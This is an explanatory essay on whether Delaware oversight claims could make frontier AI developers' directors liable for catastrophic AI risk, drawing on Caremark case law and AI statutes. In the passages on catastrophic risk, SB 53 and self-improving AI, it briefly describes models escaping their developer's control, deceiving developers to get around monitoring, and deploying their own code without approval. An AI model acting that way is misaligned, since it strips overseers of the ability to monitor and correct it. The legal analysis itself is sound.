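# Could catastrophic AI risk make company directors liable for failed oversight?

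## What is a board oversight claim?

A board oversight claim is a lawsuit alleging that a company's directors failed, in bad faith, to oversee the risks central to its business. Lawyers usually call it a Caremark claim, after the 1996 Delaware case that established the modern form of this duty. The directors need not have done anything harmful themselves. Shareholders can instead allege that the directors never set up a way for serious problems to reach the board, or that they ignored the problems reported to them. Shareholders have brought such claims over kickbacks to doctors, unreported money laundering, contaminated ice cream and airliner crashes. It is unclear whether they could bring one over the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, and the answer depends largely on corporate law that judges developed without AI in mind.

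### Directors, shareholders and Delaware

A corporation's shareholders elect a board of directors, and Delaware's corporation statute puts the company's business under the board's direction. Directors of a large company are mostly outsiders with other jobs. They appoint the chief executive and set the chief executive's pay, approve mergers and other major transactions, and leave nearly everything else to managers. Directors owe the company two fiduciary duties, the kind a trustee owes. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit.

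American courts settle disputes between directors and shareholders under the law of the state where the company is incorporated, even if its offices are elsewhere. Large companies very often incorporate in Delaware. Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta are all Delaware corporations, though they work mainly from California. Their disputes go to the Court of Chancery, a business court without juries, and on appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that Meta has a hearing there in January 2027 over its plan to create nonvoting shares. Some companies that develop AI are incorporated in other states. SpaceX, which has its own AI division, is a Texas corporation, and Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State.

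If directors neglect their duties and the company loses money, the law treats the company as the injured party, so the claim belongs to the company. A shareholder can pursue it through a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, and the shareholder gains only through the value of the shares. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, acknowledged that this can look callous. The primary victims of two airliner crashes were the dead and their families, but corporate law recognises "another set of victims", Boeing as an enterprise and its stockholders. The families get nothing from a derivative suit and have to bring their own claims.

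### The two routes to liability

For a long time, directors could defend themselves against an oversight complaint by saying that nobody had told them about the wrongdoing. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a case about employees who broke antitrust law, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing unless they had cause for suspicion.

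The Caremark case narrowed that answer. Federal prosecutors accused Caremark International, a health care company, of illegally paying doctors to refer patients covered by the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. The company pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Shareholders sued to recover the money from the directors, whom the government had never accused of anything.

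Chancellor William Allen, the judge in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), distinguished two ways a board can cost its company money. First, it may make a decision that turns out badly. The business judgment rule protects directors in this case. A court will not hold them liable, even for a decision it thinks stupid, as long as they followed a rational process or acted in good faith to advance the company's interests. Second, the board may make no decision because the problem never came to its attention. For this kind of loss, Allen read the 1963 ruling narrowly and held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system adequate to bring them timely information, including about compliance with the law. The board may judge how detailed the system should be. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making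 no attempt to have a system, would show a lack of good faith.

The Caremark shareholders gained little from the case. Allen approved the proposed settlement partly because their claims looked "extremely weak". The plaintiffs had first asked the directors who were also executives to give up stock options, but they dropped that demand in negotiation. The settlement instead contained promises about compliance, including a new board committee. Allen also called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and Delaware judges have repeated that line since.

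The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard ten years later. AmSouth, a bank in the American South, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after staff failed to report suspicious transactions, among them those of two men who ran a Ponzi scheme through accounts at a Tennessee branch. Justice Randy Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, set out two routes to liability, and courts still use them:

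- The directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- They had such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention. Plaintiffs on this route usually point to red flags, meaning warnings that reached the board and that the board ignored.

On either route, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The AmSouth shareholders could not show this. They conceded that no red flags had reached the board, and a consultant's report attached to their complaint described a compliance department of nineteen people, yearly presentations to the directors and quarterly reviews by a board committee. The compliance system had failed, but it existed and the board had used it. Holland wrote that the shareholders were trying "to equate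 a bad outcome with bad faith".

### Why carelessness is not enough

Bad faith depends on what directors knew and intended. Holland took three examples from an earlier case about the Walt Disney Company: acting for some purpose other than the company's interests, intending to violate positive law (binding statutes and regulations), and deliberately failing to act despite a known duty to do so. Oversight claims rest on the third. Gross negligence, the usual test for a breach of the duty of care, is not enough for an oversight claim.

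Allen argued that such a demanding test probably benefits shareholders, because qualified people would be less willing to join boards if a subordinate's crime could cost them their savings. On business decisions, Allen added that directors would avoid risk if they had to pay for misjudging it, whereas investors who spread their money over many companies can tolerate more risk in each one. This argument fits ordinary commercial losses better than risks that could harm millions of people who hold no shares, though the legal test does not distinguish between the two.

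A Delaware statute lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. Most large companies have one, as AmSouth did. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith. In 1996 Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care, so an exculpation clause could have barred the claim altogether. Holland moved it to the duty of loyalty, reasoning that a director who knowingly neglects the company's affairs is disloyal even without personal gain. The clause therefore does not protect a director who loses an oversight case, but the plaintiff has to prove something close to deliberate neglect. Directors who were merely careless owe no damages under such a clause, however large the loss.

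A recent case shows how much room that leaves directors. In January 2024 a door plug blew off a Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders brought a second oversight suit. They argued that nearly every update the board had received about manufacturing risks was a red flag that it ignored. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* reports that the court dismissed the suit in 2026, repeating that, to be liable, directors "must know that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations". The same judge had let the 737 MAX suit proceed five years earlier. By the time the door plug failed, however, the board had a committee on aerospace safety, which it had lacked when the two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Skadden's *Delaware court reaffirms deference to directors* (2026) lists that committee among the facts the court noted.

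### Two claims that survived dismissal

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, a large ice cream maker. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products, temporarily closed all its plants and laid off over a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The court let the suit go ahead because, on the facts alleged, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors have wide discretion over the design of such a system, but the court said they must make a good-faith effort, "i.e., try", to have one (quoted by the law firm Skadden, 2019).

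The 2021 Boeing ruling concerned the two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board did not regularly discuss safety at its meetings, and the internal body that handled safety complaints did not report to the directors. The court found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both grounds for an oversight claim, that the directors had no system for monitoring safety and that they ignored a red flag.

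Neither ruling found the directors liable. Both decided motions to dismiss, where the judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks whether they would support a claim if later proved. Boeing's directors settled within months, so that case never went to trial. The Blue Bell case did, but only in 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), published just after the trial ended and before any judgment, called a win for the directors highly probable, although days of testimony about the company's reporting system had "raised the court's eyebrows".

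Bloomberg Law called that the first Caremark trial. Yehonatan Shiman, in a post listed on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, says the first against directors of a public company was perhaps over an $8 billion claim by Meta's shareholders, which reached trial in July 2025. On either account, courts held almost no trials of such claims in the nearly thirty years after Caremark, so very few rulings address what would count as proof, though many address what a plaintiff must allege. Courts still allow new claims to proceed. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery allowed one based on sexual misconduct, which Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) describes as a rare basis for an oversight suit.

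### The early hurdles

A derivative complaint has to plead specific facts, so shareholders usually begin by requesting board minutes and other company records under section 220 of the Delaware statute. These records can support the claim, but they can also defeat it. In the door-plug suit, for example, the records Boeing handed over described detailed safety reporting to the board, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder must either ask the directors to sue or show that they could not decide the question fairly, typically because a majority of them face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Amendments in 2025 made that showing harder at public companies by strengthening the presumption that independent directors are disinterested, and the Court of Chancery first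 applied them in June 2026, according to Sidley's *Strayed from the Path*.

### Frontier developers and catastrophic risk

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. At the end of 2026, the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Meta and SpaceX also train large models. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system contributes to mass casualties, or to damage in the billions of dollars or more. For instance, a model might attack a power grid, help someone make a biological weapon, or act in ways its developer can no longer control. A company could survive an event at the lower end of this range, but an event at the upper end might leave no company or court.

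No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, by the lawyers Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026). The posts on the duty of oversight at Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, which go up to October 2026, mention no such decision either. The posts are weaker evidence than a search of the court's docket, and they don't rule out a decision by December.

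Lawyers who have written on the subject expect the existing test to apply unchanged. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI changes the evidence in these cases but not the standard, which still requires a good-faith effort from the board rather than the prevention of every failure. However, Matera is mainly concerned with companies that use AI, such as a bank whose screening software may miss money laundering. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* likewise advises boards to ask managers for an inventory of the AI their company uses. A frontier developer is in a different position because its own product is the danger. Boeing and its aircraft are a closer comparison, but Boeing's shareholders could point to two crashes and billions of dollars that the company had already lost.

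### What a plaintiff would have to establish

A shareholder who sued a frontier AI developer's directors over a catastrophic risk would have to meet several conditions, and failing even one could defeat the suit or make it worthless.

1. The risk has to be mission-critical, which is the courts' term for a risk so central to the business that the board itself must monitor it. This is easier to argue about a company that only develops AI than about one that also sells advertising and phones.
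2. The directors must have acted in bad faith. If they knew of the danger and chose to accept it, they may have made a business decision that the law protects. If they set up safety committees and published a safety framework (a policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them), they have evidence that they tried.
3. The company itself must have suffered a loss, and the board's failure must have caused it. Harm to outsiders does not count unless it comes back to the company in some form.
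4. Somebody must be able to pay. After a very large disaster the directors' own assets and their insurance may cover only a sliver of the damage.
5. A shareholder with the right to sue must exist and must want to.
6. The incident has to be serious enough to cost the company a great deal, yet small enough that the company, its shareholders and the courts survive it. The alternative is to persuade a judge to step in before any harm has occurred.

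## Is catastrophic AI risk mission-critical?

The Delaware Supreme Court brought the phrase "mission critical" into oversight law in the 2019 Blue Bell case. The court reasoned that food safety has to be one of the most central issues for a company that makes only ice cream, so the board cannot leave it entirely to managers. Judges have since used the phrase for a drug trial and for cybersecurity but have never defined it. According to *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, a post from Harvard's ethics centre, the decisions contain no clear standard.

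In the best-known complaints that survived dismissal, the risk came from the company's main product, and binding law already governed it. In the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, people had also died. Thompson Coburn's *Why ‘Mission-Critical’ Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors*, a law firm's guide for boards, offers a working test: a risk is probably mission-critical if the company cannot operate lawfully without actively monitoring it. This test relies mainly on law, and two Delaware decisions, one about a cancer drug and one about a cyberattack, suggest that this is roughly right.

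### A drug trial under federal rules

Clovis Oncology was a drug developer with no products on the market yet. Its prospects depended largely on one lung cancer drug, rociletinib, and AstraZeneca was racing to get a competing drug approved first. The account of what happened next comes from the shareholders' complaint in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019), a Delaware Court of Chancery case in which the judge took the alleged facts as true.

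The trial's main measure was the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Under the protocol Clovis had chosen, a patient counted only if a second scan confirmed the shrinkage. Management also counted unconfirmed cases and told investors that about 60% of patients had responded. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later put the confirmed figure at 40%. The directors spent hours on the trial at their meetings, and some of the slides they saw marked the company's numbers as unconfirmed, but they did nothing. Clovis raised $287 million with the help of its published figures. When regulators learned the truth, the drug was doomed and the share price fell. Clovis settled an investors' suit for $25 million in cash and $117 million in stock, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability.

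Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights doubted that anyone could show the board had no reporting system, since it reviewed the trial at every meeting. But he let the claim proceed on the allegation that the board ignored red flags. Rociletinib was Clovis's mission-critical product, and a board has to oversee a mission-critical operation more rigorously when outside regulation governs it. The complaint alleged harm to the company's finances and reputation, and the claim did not depend on anyone having died. Danger to life therefore seems to strengthen an oversight claim but not to be required for one.

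Slights also distinguished between overseeing the business risk inherent in a company's plans, such as the chance that a drug won't work, and overseeing the company's compliance with positive law. Delaware courts had been readier to find directors liable for failing to oversee compliance.

### A cyberattack on the company's own product

SolarWinds earned all its revenue from software, and its main product, Orion, needed access to customers' computer systems. According to the complaint in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2022), usually called the SolarWinds case, Russian hackers hid malicious code in Orion's updates. The attack affected as many as 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. SolarWinds shares eventually lost almost 40% of their value.

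The board's record looked poor. In the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack, the full board never discussed cybersecurity, and the plaintiffs acknowledged only one briefing to a committee in their complaint. For about two years the company had used the password "solarwinds123".

Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity is mission-critical for online service providers, but he dismissed the suit. Two functioning committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and nobody had told the directors about the password. Glasscock thought the directors were careless at worst. The shareholders also had not identified a law that the company had broken. They relied on SEC guidance from 2018, which concerned what companies disclose about cybersecurity and did not prescribe how to manage it, and on a New York Stock Exchange cybersecurity guide, which they had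 not alleged was binding. Without a binding rule, how much effort to put into keeping criminals out is a question of business risk, and Glasscock called weighing such risk "the quintessential board function".

The distinction has two justifications. First, judges consider themselves badly placed to decide after a disaster whether directors had weighed a risk correctly, but a statute gives them a fixed standard. Second, a violation connects the loss to the company's own conduct. Glasscock was unsure that this connection existed when outside criminals caused the damage. He quoted from a 2021 case about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, in which the court described the company as the victim of an illegal act "rather than the perpetrator".

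Glasscock did not rule out liability for business risk. No Delaware court had imposed it, but he could envision "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to it. On appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal for Glasscock's reasons in a short order, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Mike Bingle* (2023), and so left the question open. The Harvard post suggests that AI could be the extreme hypothetical because some of its potential harms are so large. That is a stretch, because Glasscock seems to have had in mind extreme behaviour by directors, and a large hazard does not make their behaviour extreme.

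| Company | Main product involved | Deaths | Binding law on the risk | Motion to dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell | Ice cream | Yes | Food safety rules | Denied |
| Boeing (2021) | Airliner | Yes | Aviation safety rules | Denied |
| Clovis | Leading drug candidate | None at issue | Drug trial rules | Denied |
| SolarWinds | Network software | None at issue | None that the complaint could identify | Granted |

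Law may not be the only reason the cases came out differently. Clovis's directors had the warning on slides in front of them and SolarWinds's directors did not, so SolarWinds might have won even with a cybersecurity statute in force.

### A company whose main product is a frontier model

For a developer that sells little besides access to a frontier model, the danger lies in the product itself. The knowledge of biology that makes a model useful to a vaccine researcher could also help someone make a weapon. In that respect the developer resembles Blue Bell, and it resembles Clovis even more closely, since Clovis depended on one drug, though it had others in development.

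The potential loss of life is far greater than in any of the decided cases. A defendant would answer that the deaths in the Blue Bell case had already happened, while an AI catastrophe has not. That is a serious obstacle to proving a loss, but it matters less to how central the risk is to the business. The defendant's better argument is that safety was a condition of trading for the other companies. Blue Bell could not go on selling contaminated ice cream, and Clovis could not sell a drug that regulators refused to approve. A frontier developer might sell a model for years despite a small chance that it would cause a catastrophe, and most of its customers would notice nothing.

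Glasscock's remark about victims and perpetrators also matters because a catastrophe could happen in different ways. If foreign hackers steal a model and use it to attack a power grid, the developer's position is much like that of SolarWinds. If the model escapes its developer's control and causes the damage itself, no outside criminal is involved, and Boeing is the closer precedent. The case of a customer who uses a model to make a biological weapon is harder to classify. The customer commits the crime, but the company supplied the help and may have known from its own tests that the model could provide it.

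For years the weakest point in the plaintiff's case would have been the law, because almost no binding rules addressed these dangers. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), which is aimed at companies that use AI, argues that fragmented regulation is a problem for directors because, without a compliance baseline, they cannot be sure they have done enough. After SolarWinds, the lack of a baseline looks more like a protection, because a plaintiff who cannot name a rule the company broke can allege only a failure to oversee business risk.

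### The argument about self-improving AI

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* makes the fullest case that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system modifies the machinery that produces its own abilities, is already mission-critical. Under the post's definition, a system qualifies only if its changes last into later versions, each round of changes makes it better at further rounds, and humans have only limited control over the loop. An AI agent that checks and corrects its work during a task does not qualify. The post describes self-improving systems as an active priority at frontier companies, though whether a given system meets the conditions depends on how much human review its developer keeps.

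The argument starts from the Blue Bell rule that a board needs its own reporting system for risks central to the company. If a self-improving system builds and maintains everything the company sells, a failure in that system spreads to every product at once, so the system's safety is central to the business.

The post also argues that each round of self-modification can overwrite the record connecting a model's actions to a person's decision. Unless the company keeps logs that nobody can alter, managers eventually have nothing to audit and therefore nothing to report to the directors. This results from design choices, such as switching off logs to gain speed or letting a model deploy its own code changes without approval. The post concludes that the loss of information is deliberate, a "rational economic decision" to do without costly monitoring, and that this makes bad faith easier to argue.

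The post concedes several limits to its argument. No court has held that self-improving AI is mission-critical. The Blue Bell case involved immediate physical danger and established regulation, and Delaware courts have not automatically extended its reasoning to software. The best-known American guidance on managing AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary, and failing to adopt any particular control does not prove a systematic failure. Poor governance alone is not bad faith either. The post bases its argument for bad faith on a record in which someone specifically told the directors that a design would make the system impossible to monitor, and they went ahead without requiring adequate controls.

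SolarWinds is the best counterargument. Shareholders alleged that the company had cut cybersecurity investment and told customers to disable antivirus scanning so that Orion would run. Glasscock treated these as business decisions, not red flags. Giving up logs for speed is the same sort of choice. Calling it rational and economic helps the defence, because it makes the choice look like one the business judgment rule protects. Showing that engineers chose a design also doesn't show that directors knew what it implied, and the SolarWinds shareholders failed to show that knowledge.

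The post advises a company's lawyers to present AI self-improvement to the board as a safety and compliance issue rather than a business risk. This is sensible advice, and it may make it harder for directors to claim later that they did not understand the risk. However, labelling the risk this way in board papers cannot create a legal duty. The argument that the risk is mission-critical is much stronger where a statute imposes such a duty.

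### Laws that could supply the missing duty

California enacted the first such statute in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if a frontier model would contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder,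 assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, so the definition covers harm to people and their property, whereas an oversight claim is about the company's own loss.

A frontier model, under the Act, is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

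- write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering how they test for catastrophic risk, what they do about it, and how they manage the risk from models they use internally;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, normally every three months;
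- give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the state of California within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident can count even if no one is hurt, such as when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

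New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same size thresholds, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must also register with the state. New York's Attorney General set up a unit in November to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which also reports that Illinois has its own frontier AI law starting in 2027.

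The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further in substance. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate those risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act is foreign law, but Delaware's definition of bad faith includes intent to violate "applicable positive law" and does not limit this to American statutes.

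These laws could help a shareholder in three ways. First, they turn part of a business risk into a matter of legal compliance, which the SolarWinds complaint lacked. Second, California's lawmakers found that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, so a director would have trouble calling the whole subject speculative. Third, the laws require some warnings to reach the board. Nobody told SolarWinds's directors about the password, but at a large frontier developer, a safety employee's report of a substantial catastrophic danger has to reach the directors within about three months, unless it accuses them personally.

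The closest parallel is Clovis, which chose its own trial protocol and was then legally bound to follow it. A large frontier developer likewise writes its own safety framework, and it violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow that framework. The Act also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer published reassuring test results that its directors knew to be inflated, a plaintiff could copy much of the Clovis complaint. SB 53 also strengthens the argument about self-improving AI, because switching off logs, which would otherwise be a business decision, violates the statute if the developer's framework promises to keep them.

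### Obeying the law and still running the risk

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, and to add filters if it could. Tests show that one model could, so the developer adds the filters, publishes its summaries and releases the model with some danger remaining. Somebody then defeats the filters and kills several hundred people.

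On these facts the developer has probably complied with SB 53. The Act requires a developer to describe its approach to catastrophic risk in a written framework and to follow that framework. It sets no level of danger at which releasing a model becomes unlawful, and no official has to approve the framework. A developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. If the developer has complied, its shareholders would be in the same position as those of SolarWinds, contesting a business risk. They might still argue that the directors knew the danger and accepted it, but the Act would not help them much with that argument.

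Glasscock read the SEC guidance as requiring companies to disclose how they handle cybersecurity, but not to handle it in any particular way. A court could distinguish SB 53 because, unlike the guidance, it is binding and it requires companies to follow their own frameworks. But where the Act only requires publication, a defendant has a good argument that breaking it is a failure of disclosure, not safety.

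Even a clear violation may be unrelated to the disaster. A developer that reports an incident a week late has broken the law, but the delay did not cause the incident and would matter only if a prompt report might have prevented a second one. The Stanford post accepts that a reporting failure under SB 53 does not by itself establish bad faith and should be one fact among many.

SB 53's small penalties also weaken the comparison with regulated products. Clovis's misreporting endangered the approval that most of its future depended on. A violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as a large developer. Catastrophic risk qualifies as mission-critical under Thompson Coburn's test, because a developer cannot operate lawfully without monitoring it. But a sceptical judge could reply that a company's survival hardly depends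 on obeying a law when the fine for breaking it is so small. I expect plaintiffs would answer that the law's subject matters more than the size of the fine. The Blue Bell ruling gives them some support, since the court stressed safety as well as compliance.

Shareholders also have to find out about a violation before they can plead it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The incident reports that developers file are exempt from California's public records law, so shareholders would have to look for evidence in the company's own records.

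Lawmakers could strengthen these duties or remove them. New York's governor has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Such a rule would govern the danger itself, not only what companies publish about it. In Congress, a bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so shareholders could lose the California duties even if California left its law unchanged.

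A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard. If that standard let the government block models, a frontier developer's position would be much closer to that of Clovis, which could not sell its product without a regulator's approval.

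## Does the answer change at a diversified technology company?

Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also train large models but earn most of their money from other things. Their directors could argue that catastrophic AI risk is one serious matter among dozens. Two Delaware cases about wrongdoing in one part of a large company suggest that this argument helps directors who heard nothing about the danger much more than it helps directors who were warned.

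### A small share of revenue, a large share of spending

In 2025 advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue and roughly three-quarters of Alphabet's. Amazon's cloud division, which sells most of the company's AI services, accounted for less than a fifth of Amazon's sales. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft don't report AI revenue as a separate line in their accounts. In January 2025 Microsoft said its AI business was bringing in more than $13 billion a year, under 5% of its total revenue, and the business has grown since.

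But these companies spend so much on AI that their boards can't easily call it peripheral to their plans. In 2025 capital spending was about $91 billion at Alphabet, $130 billion at Amazon and $72 billion at Meta, where it was more than a third of revenue. Microsoft spent about $88 billion in its financial year to June 2025. These totals include ordinary servers and, at Amazon, warehouses, but data centres for AI account for much of the recent growth. A plaintiff would still have to show that the danger of a catastrophe, and not only the investment, is central to the business.

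### A syringe unit inside a drug distributor

AmerisourceBergen was one of the largest drug distributors in the United States. A pharmacy in Alabama, three levels down in its corporate structure, transferred cancer drugs from single-dose vials into syringes and sold them to doctors. Manufacturers put slightly more in each vial than a dose requires. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*, the shareholders' complaint alleged that the pharmacy pooled the leftovers from many vials to fill extra syringes, worked in unclean conditions and paid higher bonuses to technicians who produced more. The pharmacy had not registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The group later paid $260 million in a criminal case and $625 million in a civil one.

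In August 2020 Vice Chancellor Glasscock, who later dismissed the SolarWinds suit, let this one proceed. He relied on three warnings, according to Troutman Pepper's *The Latest Successful Caremark Claim*. A law firm had reported that the division containing the pharmacy was outside the group's compliance system, a former executive had filed a whistleblower suit, and federal prosecutors had sent a subpoena. The directors had signed annual reports that disclosed the suit and the subpoena, so they could not claim they were unaware of either. On the facts alleged, they did nothing about any of the three warnings.

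The pharmacy was a peripheral part of the group, but that did not protect the directors. In *Delaware Court Says Board Must Properly Monitor 'Mission Critical' Compliance Risk*, Miller (2020), who writes for a firm that represents shareholders, interprets the ruling as treating the FDA rules as mission-critical to the parent company. That interpretation is of limited use against Alphabet, because AmerisourceBergen was diversified only in its structure. Its whole business was supplying medicines, and drug law governed nearly all of it, whereas AI safety law has little to do with Alphabet's search advertising.

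The suit also failed in the end. AmerisourceBergen's board appointed a special litigation committee of independent directors with authority to decide whether the suit was good for the company. Its one remaining member investigated for seven months and interviewed 67 witnesses. He concluded that the syringe unit was not mission-critical and that the board had responded to each supposed warning. The whistleblower suit looked less alarming because the version the directors knew about concerned kickbacks and pricing. The allegations about FDA rules came in an amended complaint, which the company did not see until 2016, two years after the pharmacy closed.

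Glasscock (2023), in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*, found these conclusions reasonable and dismissed the case. He was reviewing the committee's work and did not decide for himself whether the unit was mission-critical, so the ruling sets no precedent that a minor unit can't be mission-critical. But it gives a large company's directors a second chance to argue that a minor unit isn't mission-critical after a judge has let the claim proceed.

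### The pharmacies at Walmart

Walmart is a closer comparison, because medicine is a sideline of its business. Its health division, which includes more than 5,000 pharmacies, had brought in at least 8% of revenue since 2011, and opioid painkillers were only part of what the pharmacies sold. In November 2022 the company announced a $3.1 billion settlement of claims over its role in the opioid crisis. Pension funds that owned its shares sued directors and officers to recover the company's losses. Vice Chancellor Laster (2023) allowed two of their three groups of claims to proceed in *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters’ Pension Trust Fund v. Walton*.

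The first group concerned a settlement with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), in which Walmart had promised to run a compliance system for its pharmacies from 2011 to 2015. In January 2012 two board committees received a memo that reported significant remaining problems and forecast compliance only in 2017. The compliance team had estimated that it needed $40 million but received $11 million. One project broke down because Walmart had not bought enough database capacity. In 2014 the audit committee saw a photograph of scores of people queuing two hours before a pharmacy opened, with a very high number of oxycodone prescriptions among them.

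Laster inferred that the directors knew Walmart was breaking the agreement and let it continue. He also saw a motive, since opioid prescriptions produced pharmacy sales and brought in customers who then bought other things. A product with a modest share of revenue can matter a good deal to the main business, and so may a free AI assistant that keeps people using a company's search engine. The second group of claims, about the pharmacies' conduct after the agreement expired, survived for similar reasons. By then the company also faced many lawsuits and a criminal investigation.

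The dismissed claims concerned Walmart's work as a wholesaler supplying its own pharmacies. Laster thought the complaint supported an inference that Walmart had broken the law there too. For instance, when a pharmacy's order exceeded a limit, Walmart shipped up to the limit and passed the rest to another distributor. But the plaintiffs could not show that any director knew about this practice. The surviving claims involved the same company, drugs and federal statute. The main difference was that the directors had received warnings about the pharmacies.

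Laster did not find that the directors had acted in bad faith. Walmart had blacked out so much of the records it gave the shareholders that he drew many inferences against the defendants, as the rules require at that stage. He found it "hard to believe" that experienced outside directors would ignore such warnings, and thought the redacted passages probably held the explanation. The case did not go to trial, and the court approved a $123 million settlement in December 2024, according to Berman Tabacco (2025), a law firm that represented one of the pension funds.

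### When a small share does help

The small share of shipments alleged to be illegal helped the directors of UPS, the delivery company, in *Horman v. Abney*, a 2017 case that Laster distinguished from Walmart's. UPS had agreed with New York to stop delivering untaxed cigarettes. According to the complaint, it then made about 78,000 illegal shipments between 2010 and 2014. UPS was delivering more than 18 million packages a day, so these were fewer than one in 200,000. The court refused to infer bad faith from that ratio alone. Such a small part of the business is weak evidence of what a board knew, and the directors had little reason to want the profit from it.

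A frontier model is not hidden in the accounts in this way, because the board approves tens of billions of dollars of spending on AI. But if one team's tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the team's managers told nobody, Alphabet's directors might know as little about that danger as Walmart's did about the wholesale orders.

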